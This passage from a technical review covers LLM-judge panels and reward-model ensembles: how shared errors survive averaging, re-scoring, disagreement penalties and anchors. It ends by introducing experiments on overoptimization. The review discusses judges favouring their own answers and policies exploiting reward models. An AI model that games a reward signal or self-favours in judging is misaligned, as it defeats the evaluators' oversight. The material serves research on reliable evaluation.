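The case for panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most researchers who needed a language model as a judge used GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, at less than a seventh of the price. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

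| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but so did the panel's best member. The panel's agreement was higher than that member's by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and lower by 0.006 on the third. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on this task. On Natural Questions, a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.627 to 0.725.

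Pooling had a clearer benefit for fairness between the models being evaluated. On one of two harder question sets, every model that also served as a judge graded itself more generously than the other judges did. Overall, the gap between a judge's grades and human grades had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. If the judges come from different model families, each judge's preference for its own answers is an error the others don't share, and averaging is good at reducing such errors.

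### Weighting the estimators

A developer might hope to do better than a plain average by giving some estimators more weight. The weights have to sum to 1, or the combination would misstate the true value. But then

Σ w_j(c_i + u_ij) = c_i + Σ w_j·u_ij,

so an error that every estimator makes to the same degree comes through in full, whatever the weights.

Weighting estimators can remove an error they share only if the error is larger in some than in others. Suppose one reward model overrates answers by half a point per 100 extra words, and another by a full point. Twice the first score minus the second has no length error, but it is noisier. If the two models' private errors are equally large, this combination has ten times the private variance of their plain average.

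Covariance weighting chooses the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error, given an estimate of every variance and correlation. If the variances are all equal and the correlations are all equal, the best weights are equal too, and the result is a plain average. If they differ, the best weights can be negative. With two estimators whose errors have correlation r, the weaker one should get no weight when the standard deviation of its error is 1/r times the other's, and a negative weight when it is larger than that. At r = 0.8 the threshold is a ratio of 1.25, and near it a small mistake in the estimated correlation can change whether the weaker estimator's score is added or subtracted.

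This helps explain why Kohli got uneven results from weights of this kind. The weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Afrin and Shihab did not allow negative weights in their audit. Covariance weighting then chose a correct answer on 13 of the 120 mathematics problems, compared with 12 for the plain average and 9 for the best single reward model. A perfect chooser would have chosen correctly on 44. None of the five other rules they tried differed reliably from the plain average in how often it chose a correct answer.

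One of those rules, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), has done better elsewhere. It is designed to separate quality from shared errors using only the judges' scores, without known answers. It models how the scores vary together using a few hidden factors that each affect many judges, plus direct links between particular judges. One factor should be quality, and the others might be length or style. CARE treats the factor behind the most shared variation as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

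Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges. On six datasets of numerical ratings, its average distance from the human rating was 5% to 33% smaller than the plain average's. Some of this improvement may come from better calibration rather than better ranking, because the distance also includes errors that are the same for every option. But CARE also had the highest accuracy on five of six datasets of classifications and comparisons. On pairs of summaries, for example, it agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the plain average and 72% for the best alternative.

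Those accuracy figures come from the better of two versions of CARE on each dataset, and the versions can differ widely. On a set of paired forum answers, one version was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, while the plain average was right 63% of the time. A developer without known answers would have to pick the better version in advance.

CARE also leaves much of a shared error in place. Zhao and colleagues used answers to which other researchers had added emojis or a fake citation without changing the substance, and measured how far these additions moved the combined scores. The scores moved about a quarter less with CARE than with the plain average.

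CARE depends on quality being the strongest source of shared variation in the judges' scores. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the most biased judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings where this is a risk. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, CARE chose a correct answer on 11 problems, one fewer than the plain average. The audit used five reward models, fewer than the original tests, and a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

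Wang and colleagues use known answers from the start to set the weights. Their method draws candidate answers to a few prompts, checks which are right, and adjusts the weights so that the combined score favours the correct ones. A reward model that is wrong more often than right can get a negative weight. In their tests on illustrated science questions and school mathematics, the method reduced the harm from faulty reward models while keeping the benefit of good ones.

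## Scoring the winner again with a second estimator

Averaging uses every estimator to choose an option. The standard correction for selection bias is to choose with one estimator and use a separate one to value the chosen option. Suppose thirty options are all worth zero, and two estimators make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The first estimator's score for its winner averages 2.04. The second estimator's score for the same option averages zero, because its error is independent of the error that made the option win.

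An analyst with only one set of data can create two estimators by splitting the data at random, using one half to choose an option and the other to estimate its value. Hu and Tang did something similar when they measured their winning rewrites on 600 separate questions.

Re-scoring corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, so it can't reduce regret. Splitting the data increases regret, because the choice then uses only half of it. If the thirty options' true values and the errors from the full data both have a standard deviation of 1, choosing with half the data raises regret from 0.60 to 0.86. With two estimators, each as accurate as the full data, choosing by their average would cut regret to 0.37 but leave no independent estimator to value the winner.

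### Double Q-learning

The same cure is well known in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. Its Q-value for action a in situation s, written Q(s,a), estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the program observes a reward and a new situation s′, and moves Q(s,a) toward

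reward + γ·max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The maximum is a winner's score, so it tends to be too high. The update then passes the overestimate back to the earlier action, whose Q-value may feed into further updates.

As a remedy, *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes keeping two sets of Q-values, A and B, and training them on different experiences. To update A, the program finds the action with the highest A-value in s′ but uses that action's B-value in the formula. To update B, it swaps their roles.

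Van Hasselt tested both methods on roulette, with 170 possible bets and an option to walk away. Almost every one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, or at about $9.60 with a faster learning schedule. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much more quickly.

Double Q-learning can also produce values that are too low. The formula requires the value of the best action, but the B-value is, on average, the true value of the action with the highest A-value. The shortfall is the regret from choosing that action, which would be 0.60 in the example with thirty unequal options.

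### When the second estimator shares the first one's errors

Let e_i be the first estimator's error on option i and f_i the second's. Leave aside any constant error, which would remain in full if both estimators had it. Suppose the two errors are jointly normal with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, and that they are independent across options and unrelated to true value. Then

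f_i = r·e_i + d_i,

where d_i is the part of the second error that the first does not predict. The covariance of d_i with e_i is rσ² − rσ² = 0, and for jointly normal variables this means they are independent. The first estimator alone picks the winner w, so the selection doesn't favour high or low values of d, and d_w averages zero. Therefore

average of f_w = r × average of e_w.

The second estimator overstates the winner by r times the first one's overstatement. For thirty equal options, re-scoring the winner reduces the selection bias from 2.04 to 0 if r is 0, but only to 1.22 if r is 0.6. The remaining fraction of the bias is also r when the options differ in true value.

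Averaging more re-scorers doesn't reduce the overstatement. If each one's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first estimator's, each overstates the winner by 40% of the original amount on average, and so does their mean, however many there are.

A more precise re-scorer doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. If the estimators differ in precision, the fraction of the bias that remains is the variance of the shared error divided by the variance of the first estimator's total error, so the second estimator's private error doesn't affect it. A noisy re-scorer that makes different mistakes is therefore less biased than a precise one that makes the same mistakes, although its score for any single winner is less reliable.

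The drop from the first score to the second averages (1 − r) times the selection bias, so an analyst who knows r can estimate the bias from the drop. In the example with r at 0.6, the drop is 0.82, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the original bias of about 2.04. But r can't be determined from the two scores alone, and the same drop would imply a bias of 0.82 if r were 0 and 4.1 if r were 0.8.

### Asking the same model again

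A language-model judge may give the same answer different scores on different runs, because it generates its verdict partly at random. A second run removes the part of the winner's overestimate that came from this sampling noise, but not the part that came from the model's bias, which is the same in both runs. If bias accounts for 80% of the variance of the judge's errors, r is 0.8 and the second run retains 80% of the overestimate. A judge from another company may do better, but judges tend to favour models that make similar mistakes to their own.

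Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) adapted double Q-learning to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Their method, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network in training as the second estimator. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari video games and found that it overestimated its future rewards in all but one.

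They then trained two estimators, each on different batches of experience. When the two shared most of their network, overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games. It fell further when the estimators shared fewer layers, and with two separate networks it often turned into underestimation. In tests on 11 games, giving each estimator its own store of experience also reduced overestimation.

More accurate values did not always produce better play. The versions with shared layers scored 31% and 32% higher than Double DQN on the researchers' overall measure, and the version with separate networks scored 23% higher. Giving the separate networks separate experience made them play much worse. Each estimator then had less to learn from, much as choosing with half of a data set is less accurate than choosing with all of it.

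### Re-scoring best-of-n with other reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, directly measured correlated errors in reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then trained each one on preference data with five more seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size for each task.

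In one experiment, a reward model chose the best of n summaries of a Reddit post, and the other reward models scored its choice. For the largest models, a single random summary scored 0.673 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.881 according to the model that chose it, 2.631 according to models with the same pretraining, and 2.349 according to models with different pretraining. Re-scoring removed about 11% of the apparent gain when the models shared their pretraining and 24% when they did not.

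The table gives the corresponding figures for all three sizes and for a second task, in which the models chose among 32 replies in a dialogue.

| Task | Parameters in reward model | Apparent gain | Removed by models with same pretraining | Removed by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 1.392 | 6% | 20% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 2.122 | 8% | 26% |
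| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 2.208 | 11% | 24% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 1.605 | 8% | 22% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 770 million | 1.564 | 10% | 21% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 3 billion | 1.705 | 11% | 19% |

Models with different pretraining removed about a fifth to a quarter of the gain in every case. They agreed much less about which option was best. Two of the largest models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, yet each gave the other's choice a high score. Models can therefore disagree often about the winner and still share a large error.

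The amount of searching made little difference to these percentages. For the largest summarization models, re-scoring with a differently pretrained estimator removed about 24% of the gain whether the choice was among 2 summaries or 64. The normal model predicts this, because the second score rises in fixed proportion to the first.

### Real improvement or shared error

It is tempting to treat the remaining 76% as real improvement. But in the normal model, the share of the gain that survives re-scoring is

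(σ_μ² + variance of shared error)/(σ_μ² + variance of shared error + variance of private error),

where σ_μ² is the variance of true value, as before. This is simply the correlation between the two models' scores. True value and shared error both raise it, and they do so in exactly the same way.

Suppose the scores of the largest summarization models have a variance of 100 in some unit, and 24 of that is private error. If the other 76 is all true value, the whole remaining gain of 1.68 is real. If 26 is true value and 50 is shared error, the real gain is only 0.57. Every reward model produces the same scores in both cases, so re-scoring within this group cannot distinguish them. The correlation r between the models' errors could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76.

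Re-scoring can miss an error that the re-scorer shares with the original scorer. Models with the same pretraining left in place about 13% of the gain that models with different pretraining removed. Without the second group, that 13% would have looked like improvement. All 25 models also had the same architecture and learned from the same preference labels, so an error from either source would remain after both kinds of re-scoring.

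Splitting the preference data would remove only some of these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, used one to train a policy, and scored the policy with the other. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the problem.

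Separating real improvement from shared error in the remainder requires a measurement of true value from outside the ensemble. For the summaries, people could compare a sample of the winners with a sample of randomly chosen ones. If their judgements shared the biases of the original preference labels, part of the shared error would again count as improvement.

### A policy judged by the model that chose it

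The same problem affects studies that use a statistical model to make decisions about people, such as which discount to offer a customer or where to settle a refugee. Researchers can't observe what would have happened under decisions nobody made, so they often fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that reported gains from decisions optimized this way. Of these, 53 estimated the gain from model predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. Four trained a separate evaluation model on separate data.

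Separate data protects against random error but not against bias. Let R(x,t) be the amount by which the evaluation model overestimates the value of decision t for person x. A policy's estimated value exceeds its true value by the average of R over the decisions it makes. That average is zero in expectation if R is random noise from a separate sample, but not if the selection and evaluation models overestimate the same decisions because they have the same form.

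Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a second sample doesn't help. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks at 100 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, and then drops sharply to zero at the maximum. The analyst has unlimited data on randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line through zero. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6, but it leads the analyst to choose the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. A line fitted to a second sample would be identical, so the two lines' errors have a correlation of 1.

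In their refugee simulation, the researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees and used the models to place 1,000 new ones in 43 locations. The usual method reported false gains of around 60%. Each refugee's chance of finding work depended partly on the person and partly on the location, but no one was better suited to one location than another. With every place filled, moving people around could change who was likely to find work but not how many people were expected to find it.

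They also re-scored the chosen placements with 250 models trained on random resamples of the original data. For a regularized logistic regression, the false gains under the new models were at least as large as under the original model. For boosted decision trees, the false gain shrank but remained large. With a third method, based on random forests, most of the false gain disappeared in this simulation, but the method had sizable errors in others.

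### Using real outcomes instead

Bastani and colleagues recommend valuing a policy with real outcomes that were not used to choose it. If past placements were random, a researcher can look at the refugees who happened to go where the policy would have sent them. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely, so that the group represents all the refugees. The estimate uses no predictions and is unbiased if the probabilities are known, but it can be very noisy. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone by chance to the location the policy recommends for them.

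A variant called augmented IPW starts from a model's predictions and corrects them using the errors the model made on those same refugees. The model can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the correction comes from real outcomes, though an inaccurate model does make the estimate less precise.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to the data behind one of the original refugee studies. The original model implied that better placement would raise employment by 13.2 percentage points, from a base of 33.7%. IPW gave 14.2 points and augmented IPW gave 9.6. Both 95% intervals included zero, but grouping the smallest locations together gave higher estimates with intervals that excluded zero. The researchers found no evidence that selection bias had inflated the original result. They suggest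 that regularization may have made the original model understate the differences between locations, which would offset the bias.

A randomized trial provides stronger evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) studied about 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland, each a person or a family. Half received a placement recommendation from an algorithm designed to maximize employment, and half received one that imitated existing practice. Over the next three years, the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 10%. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, after the main disruption from COVID-19, the gain was about 17%.

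Better matching can therefore produce real gains. The trial's gains are smaller than the 22–75% in earlier studies, but the Swiss algorithm had no data on education or work experience and had to meet strict quotas for each region. Both limited what it could achieve, so the gap doesn't measure the earlier studies' selection bias.

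## Penalizing disagreement, and the errors on which all estimators agree

An ensemble shows both the average score for each option and how much its members disagree about it. A developer can treat disagreement as a warning and penalize the options that cause it. A policy then gains less from an answer that only one faulty reward model scores highly.

### The lowest score and the penalized average

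Coste and colleagues define two cautious rules for reward models. One gives each answer the lowest score any member gives it. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' scores from their average. A common variant subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Bai, Wang and colleagues, uses this variant for programs that learn to act from a fixed record of past decisions.

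The lowest score prevents overestimates if, for every option, at least one member does not overestimate it. Write L_i for the lowest score of option i, so that L_i ≤ μ_i under this condition. Let w be the option that the rule chooses and b the truly best one. Then

μ_w ≥ L_w ≥ L_b,

so the regret, μ_b − μ_w, is at most μ_b − L_b. The winner's score is never too high, and the regret is at most the amount by which the lowest score undervalues the best option. That amount can still be large, because a single member that badly underrates the best answer can cause the rule to reject it.

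The penalized average needs a similar condition. In Bai and colleagues' version, the penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error everywhere. They argue that, in a simple linear setting, the suitably scaled spread of an ensemble estimates such a penalty. With neural networks, penalizing values on the recorded data was not enough, so they also trained the ensemble members to give lower values to unrecorded actions on which the members disagreed.

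The three answers in the earlier table of scores violate the condition. Answer C is worth 7, but the reward models score it 10, 11 and 15. Its lowest score ties with answer A's, though A is worth 10. Subtracting one standard deviation from each answer's average leaves C ahead, 9.8 to 9.6. Subtracting two puts A ahead, 8.2 to 7.7. A wins there only because the private errors on C are more spread out. If C's scores had been 11, 12 and 13, C would have won whether the answers were ranked by lowest score or by average minus any number of standard deviations.

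Correlation between estimators makes it common for all of them to overrate the same option. Suppose five estimators have normal errors that average zero and have a correlation of 0.5. Each estimator's error on option i is then the sum of a shared error c_i and a private error with the same variance. All five overrate the option if −c_i is smaller than every private error. Because −c_i and the five private errors are independent draws from the same distribution, this happens one time in six. If the estimators' errors were independent, it would happen one time in 32. On a list of thirty options, all five estimators would therefore overrate about five options instead of one. The lowest-score rule tends to choose one of these, because even their lowest scores are too high.

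### When a penalty improves the choice

Penalizing disagreement among an option's scores improves the ranking only if private errors are larger on some options than on others. If the errors are normal and have the same variance on every option, the spread of an option's scores is statistically independent of the error in their average, so penalizing the spread only adds noise to the ranking. In that case, taking the lowest of five scores is also noisier than averaging them. It lowers every option's score by the same amount on average and leaves 45% of the private variance, compared with 20% for the average.

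Each estimator's private errors may well be larger on answers unlike those in the training data. Such answers would then be selected too often, because noisier scores are more likely to be very high by chance. Penalizing disagreement counteracts this, much like a rough version of Smith and Winkler's correction, which shrinks noisy estimates more than precise ones.

In Afrin and Shihab's audit on school mathematics, ranking answers by their lowest score or by the penalized average led to a correct choice on only one more problem than ranking them by the plain average. After adjusting for each rule's usual level of scores, both cautious rules also overstated the winner more than the plain average did. One small task with few correct answers is too little evidence to show which rule chooses better, but the larger overstatement would be expected if the cautious rules mainly added noise.

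### What disagreement measures

The variance of the members' scores for an option, written D_i, is a standard measure of disagreement:

D_i = (1/J)·Σ(V_ij − V̄_i)²,

where V̄_i is the average score and the sum runs over the J estimators. The true value μ_i, the constant error a and the shared error c_i are the same for every estimator, so subtracting the average removes all three. Only the private errors remain:

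D_i = (1/J)·Σ(u_ij − ū_i)² = (1/J)·Σu_ij² − ū_i².

The average of the squared private errors has expected value Var(u), and the squared average has expected value Var(u)/J. Therefore

expected disagreement = (J−1)/J·Var(u).

By the earlier variance formula, the error of the average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Averaging reduces the private errors u but leaves the shared error c unchanged, and disagreement depends only on the private errors.

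The table compares two ensembles of five estimators whose members are about equally accurate. Each ensemble chooses among thirty options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Members disagree, average is fairly safe | Members agree, average is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error variance | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Private error variance | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.80 | 0.04 |
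| Error variance of the average | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Selection bias | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Regret | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The ensemble with one twentieth of the disagreement has nearly three times the regret, so a developer who preferred it for its consistency would make worse choices.

Disagreement can also come from differences that don't affect the choice. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt two points higher than the other judges, disagreement rises on that prompt but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting the judges on a common scale overall doesn't remove such offsets on individual prompts. When they fitted the simple model to two real reward models, it implied a disagreement of 0.147, compared with a measured value of 0.176.

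### An early test on summaries

Researchers had reason to doubt ensemble disagreement before they began using it against overoptimization. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons.

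They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label, on the theory that labels are most informative where its members disagree. With 4,096 labels, this did no better than choosing comparisons at random. Similar methods had worked in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and video-game tasks in an earlier study.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and measured how far new ensembles' predictions differed from these. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead.

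The disagreement formula supports that explanation, but private errors of similar size on every summary would also produce a weak correlation. Gleave and Irving speculated that thousands of ensemble members might be enough. A larger ensemble estimates the spread of private errors more precisely, but it can't detect errors that all its members share.

### Two versions of the truth behind the same scores

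Perhaps some cleverer statistic could reveal the shared error that disagreement misses. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can do so without further assumptions or outside information. Choose any amounts h_i that average zero over the options, add h_i to the true value of option i, and subtract it from the shared error:

(μ_i + h_i) + a + (c_i − h_i) + u_ij = μ_i + a + c_i + u_ij = V_ij.

Every score is the same as before, so any statistic calculated from the scores gives the same result for both versions of the truth, even though the shared errors differ. Adding estimators or data doesn't help, because the same h_i cancels in every score.

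For example, the two versions below use the three answers from the first table. Both have a constant error of 2 and the same private errors, so all nine individual scores are the same too.

| Answer | Average score | True value, original | Shared error, original | True value, alternative | Shared error, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
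| C | 12 | 7 | +3 | 10 | 0 |

Choosing C has a regret of 3 in the original version, but C is the best answer in the alternative version, where the average ranks all three correctly.

Assumptions that rule out most choices of h can get around the limit. For CARE, the method for finding hidden factors behind judges' scores, Zhao and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and affect the judges in distinct patterns. They prove that the factors can then be recovered, except for their order and sign. The proof does not establish which factor is quality, so CARE still depends on quality causing the most shared variation.

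Researchers can also alter the inputs in ways that should not affect the verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used such changes in a risk score for verdicts by panels of language-model judges. The score rises when the panel's combined probability is close to even, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when verdicts are sensitive to swapping the order of the answers or changing the grading instructions.

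A panel of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. In the half of cases with the lowest risk scores, the panel was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% in the half selected using the best of four simpler measures. The risk score was also better than those measures at finding errors when at least 80% of the judges agreed, and in one case it flagged a unanimous wrong verdict.

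This doesn't contradict the proof. Disagreement and low confidence can correlate with shared errors in practice, for example if difficult questions increase both shared and private errors. The swapping test also uses the outside knowledge that the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. It can expose a shared preference for whichever answer comes first, but not for long answers, because swapping doesn't change their length. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict when the judges share biases.

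### Measuring errors against an anchor

The most direct way to detect shared error is to use an anchor, a measurement of true value from outside the ensemble. Most anchors contain errors of their own. Suppose an anchor gives option i the value μ_i + η_i, where η_i is independent noise with variance τ². The measured error of estimator j is then

V_ij − (μ_i + η_i) = a + c_i + u_ij − η_i.

The anchor's error η_i shifts every estimator's measured error by the same amount, just as a shared error would. It therefore raises the apparent variance of the shared error to Var(c) + τ² but doesn't change the disagreement between estimators.

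This effect can be large. If four estimators have independent errors and the anchor is as noisy as each of them, their measured errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the four appear equivalent to only 1.6 independent estimators. Afrin and Shihab estimated about the same for four real reward models. Their estimates alone therefore cannot rule out independent errors, although other evidence makes independence unlikely.

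A second anchor can remove the false shared error. Let e_i be the error of the average score, without the constant part, and let the two anchors have errors η_i and ζ_i. Multiply the error measured against one anchor by the error measured against the other:

(e_i − η_i)(e_i − ζ_i) = e_i² − e_i·ζ_i − e_i·η_i + η_i·ζ_i.

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of e_i, the last three terms average zero, so the average product is the variance of e_i. Afrin and Shihab checked this by simulating four estimators with r = 0.5, where the true variance is 0.625.

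| Noise variance of each anchor | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Independent anchors are harder to find outside a simulation. If two anchors share an error that the estimators don't have, part of the false shared error remains. If the anchors and the estimators all score long answers too high, the subtraction hides a real shared error.

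Afrin and Shihab tried two held-out reward models from different families as anchors. The anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The average regret on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 when measured by one anchor and 7.3 when measured by the other.

### Why 80 pairs proved nothing

Some tasks have an exact check, such as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. Afrin and Shihab used an exact check as one anchor and a held-out reward model as the other when they tried to guarantee a limit on the ensemble's error. For each of 80 problems, they took two answers and subtracted one's measured error from the other's, which cancels the constant error. They did this once with each anchor and multiplied the two differences. Half the average product estimates the variance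 of the remaining error.

For 97.5% confidence with m pairs, the guarantee's safety margin is

4·√(log 40/(2m)),

where the 4 comes from the widest range the products could have. With 80 pairs this gives the margin of 0.61 mentioned earlier, about 36 times the typical estimate of 0.017. The margin shrinks with the square root of m, so matching the estimate takes about 36² times as many pairs, hence the figure of roughly 100,000.

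Even that many pairs would not make the guarantee useful for a search over 32 answers. With a variance of 0.017, about one answer in 240 could still be overrated by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest error the guarantee allows for. A set of 32 answers would then include at least one such answer about 13% of the time, but the guarantee permits a failure rate of only 2.5%. A useful guarantee would also need evidence about how often large errors occur.

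It is much easier to estimate how much the winners are overrated on average. A single noisy anchor is enough, because its noise averages out across the winners if it played no part in choosing them. If the winners' errors and the anchor's noise each have a standard deviation of 1, checking 200 winners gives the average overestimate with a standard error of 0.1. The anchor must still be free of the ensemble's biases, and the developer has to repeat the check when the policy starts to write different kinds of answers.

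### How often all the estimators fail at once

Cautious rules and votes are most vulnerable when every member makes the same mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that, with three or more members, the correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often this happens.

Suppose three models each fail on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter of them. The correlation between any two models' failures is then zero, but the number of questions on which all three fail still depends on how much the pairs' shared failures overlap.

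| Pattern of failures | All three fail | Majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always one or three models fail, all four combinations equally likely | 25% | 25% |
| Always none or two models fail, all four combinations equally likely | 0% | 75% |

The pattern with the most joint failures has the most accurate vote, so pairwise correlations don't determine a vote's accuracy either. The earlier figure, that five estimators all overrate one option in six, depends on assuming normal errors as well as a correlation of 0.5.

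Chen measured joint failures for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Therefore, no vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The best single model scored 83.6%.

A statistical model with normal errors, fitted to the correlation between each pair of models, predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. Chen also tested a simpler version, based on the average correlation, on groups of different sizes. Its prediction matched the observed rate of joint failure for pairs, but for all 67 models the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

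Chen explains the growing gap with a simple mixture. If a fraction π of problems defeats every model, and each model fails independently with probability α on the rest, then all m models fail on a fraction

π + (1−π)·α^m

of problems. As m grows, this falls toward π and no further. The normal model assumes a smooth range of difficulty, so its prediction keeps falling toward zero.

With only 17 joint failures, the size of the gap is uncertain. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, much as a noisy anchor creates a false shared error. About nine faulty problems among the 330 would account for the whole gap. But Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where the computer ran each solution against tests. All 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems, about three times as many as the simpler prediction.

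Multiple-choice tests can also make a group of models look more diverse than it is, because some of the models will pick the right option by guessing. The 52 models tested on 130 multiple-choice questions from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond never all got the same question wrong. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of the benchmark's questions and had five language models grade the free-form answers, there were 10 questions that every tested model got wrong.

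*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also shows that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average measured correlation can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. The researchers tested one rule that discounts agreement among judges with correlated errors and another that counts only support from outside a vulnerable group. Each worked better for a different pattern of errors, so they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule. On eight sets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples each, this procedure chose the plain majority vote every time.

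### Pessimism that turns into optimism

The way an ensemble is trained can create shared errors, even if its members start out different. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (*Why So Pessimistic?*, 2022) found this in reinforcement learning from fixed records. The estimators learn Q-values, and each update moves a Q-value toward a target that depends on the value of the next situation.

Many methods calculate one cautious target from the whole ensemble, such as the average next value minus the standard deviation, and train every member on it. All members then learn any error in that target. The alternative is to train each member on a target from its own predictions and subtract the standard deviation only when using the finished ensemble.

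Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the resulting penalties mathematically for idealized, infinitely wide networks. Each penalty combines the members' differences at many points in the data, weighted by how values at one point affect those at another. With separate targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the weighted sum of these differences, which can't be negative. With a shared target, it is the weighted sum of their standard deviations. This sum can be negative because some weights can be negative, since raising a network's value at one point may lower it at another.

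For example, suppose the differences at two points are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and weights of 1 and −0.8. Separate targets give a penalty of √(1² + 1.6²), or 1.9. A shared target gives 1 − 1.6, or −0.6. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the value by 0.6, so a penalty meant to make the estimate pessimistic makes it optimistic. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with simple linear estimators, the penalty raised at least one value in this way.

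The programs for shared and separate targets differed by only two lines of code, but the choice between them also mattered in standard tests. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a maze, ensembles with shared targets failed completely, with either 4 or 64 members, while ensembles with separate targets did better than the best earlier method. On simpler movement tasks, four members trained on a shared lowest-score target did as well as four with separate targets, but with 64 members the shared version became much worse on 7 of 12 tasks.

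## What happened when policies were optimized against reward-model ensembles

In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization, in which a policy's scores keep rising while its true quality falls. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with cautious scoring rules nearly eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but leave the errors that all the members share. Later experiments have mostly supported Eisenstein and colleagues.

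### Training on labels from a gold model

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Because human labellers often disagree, they also repeated the experiment with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

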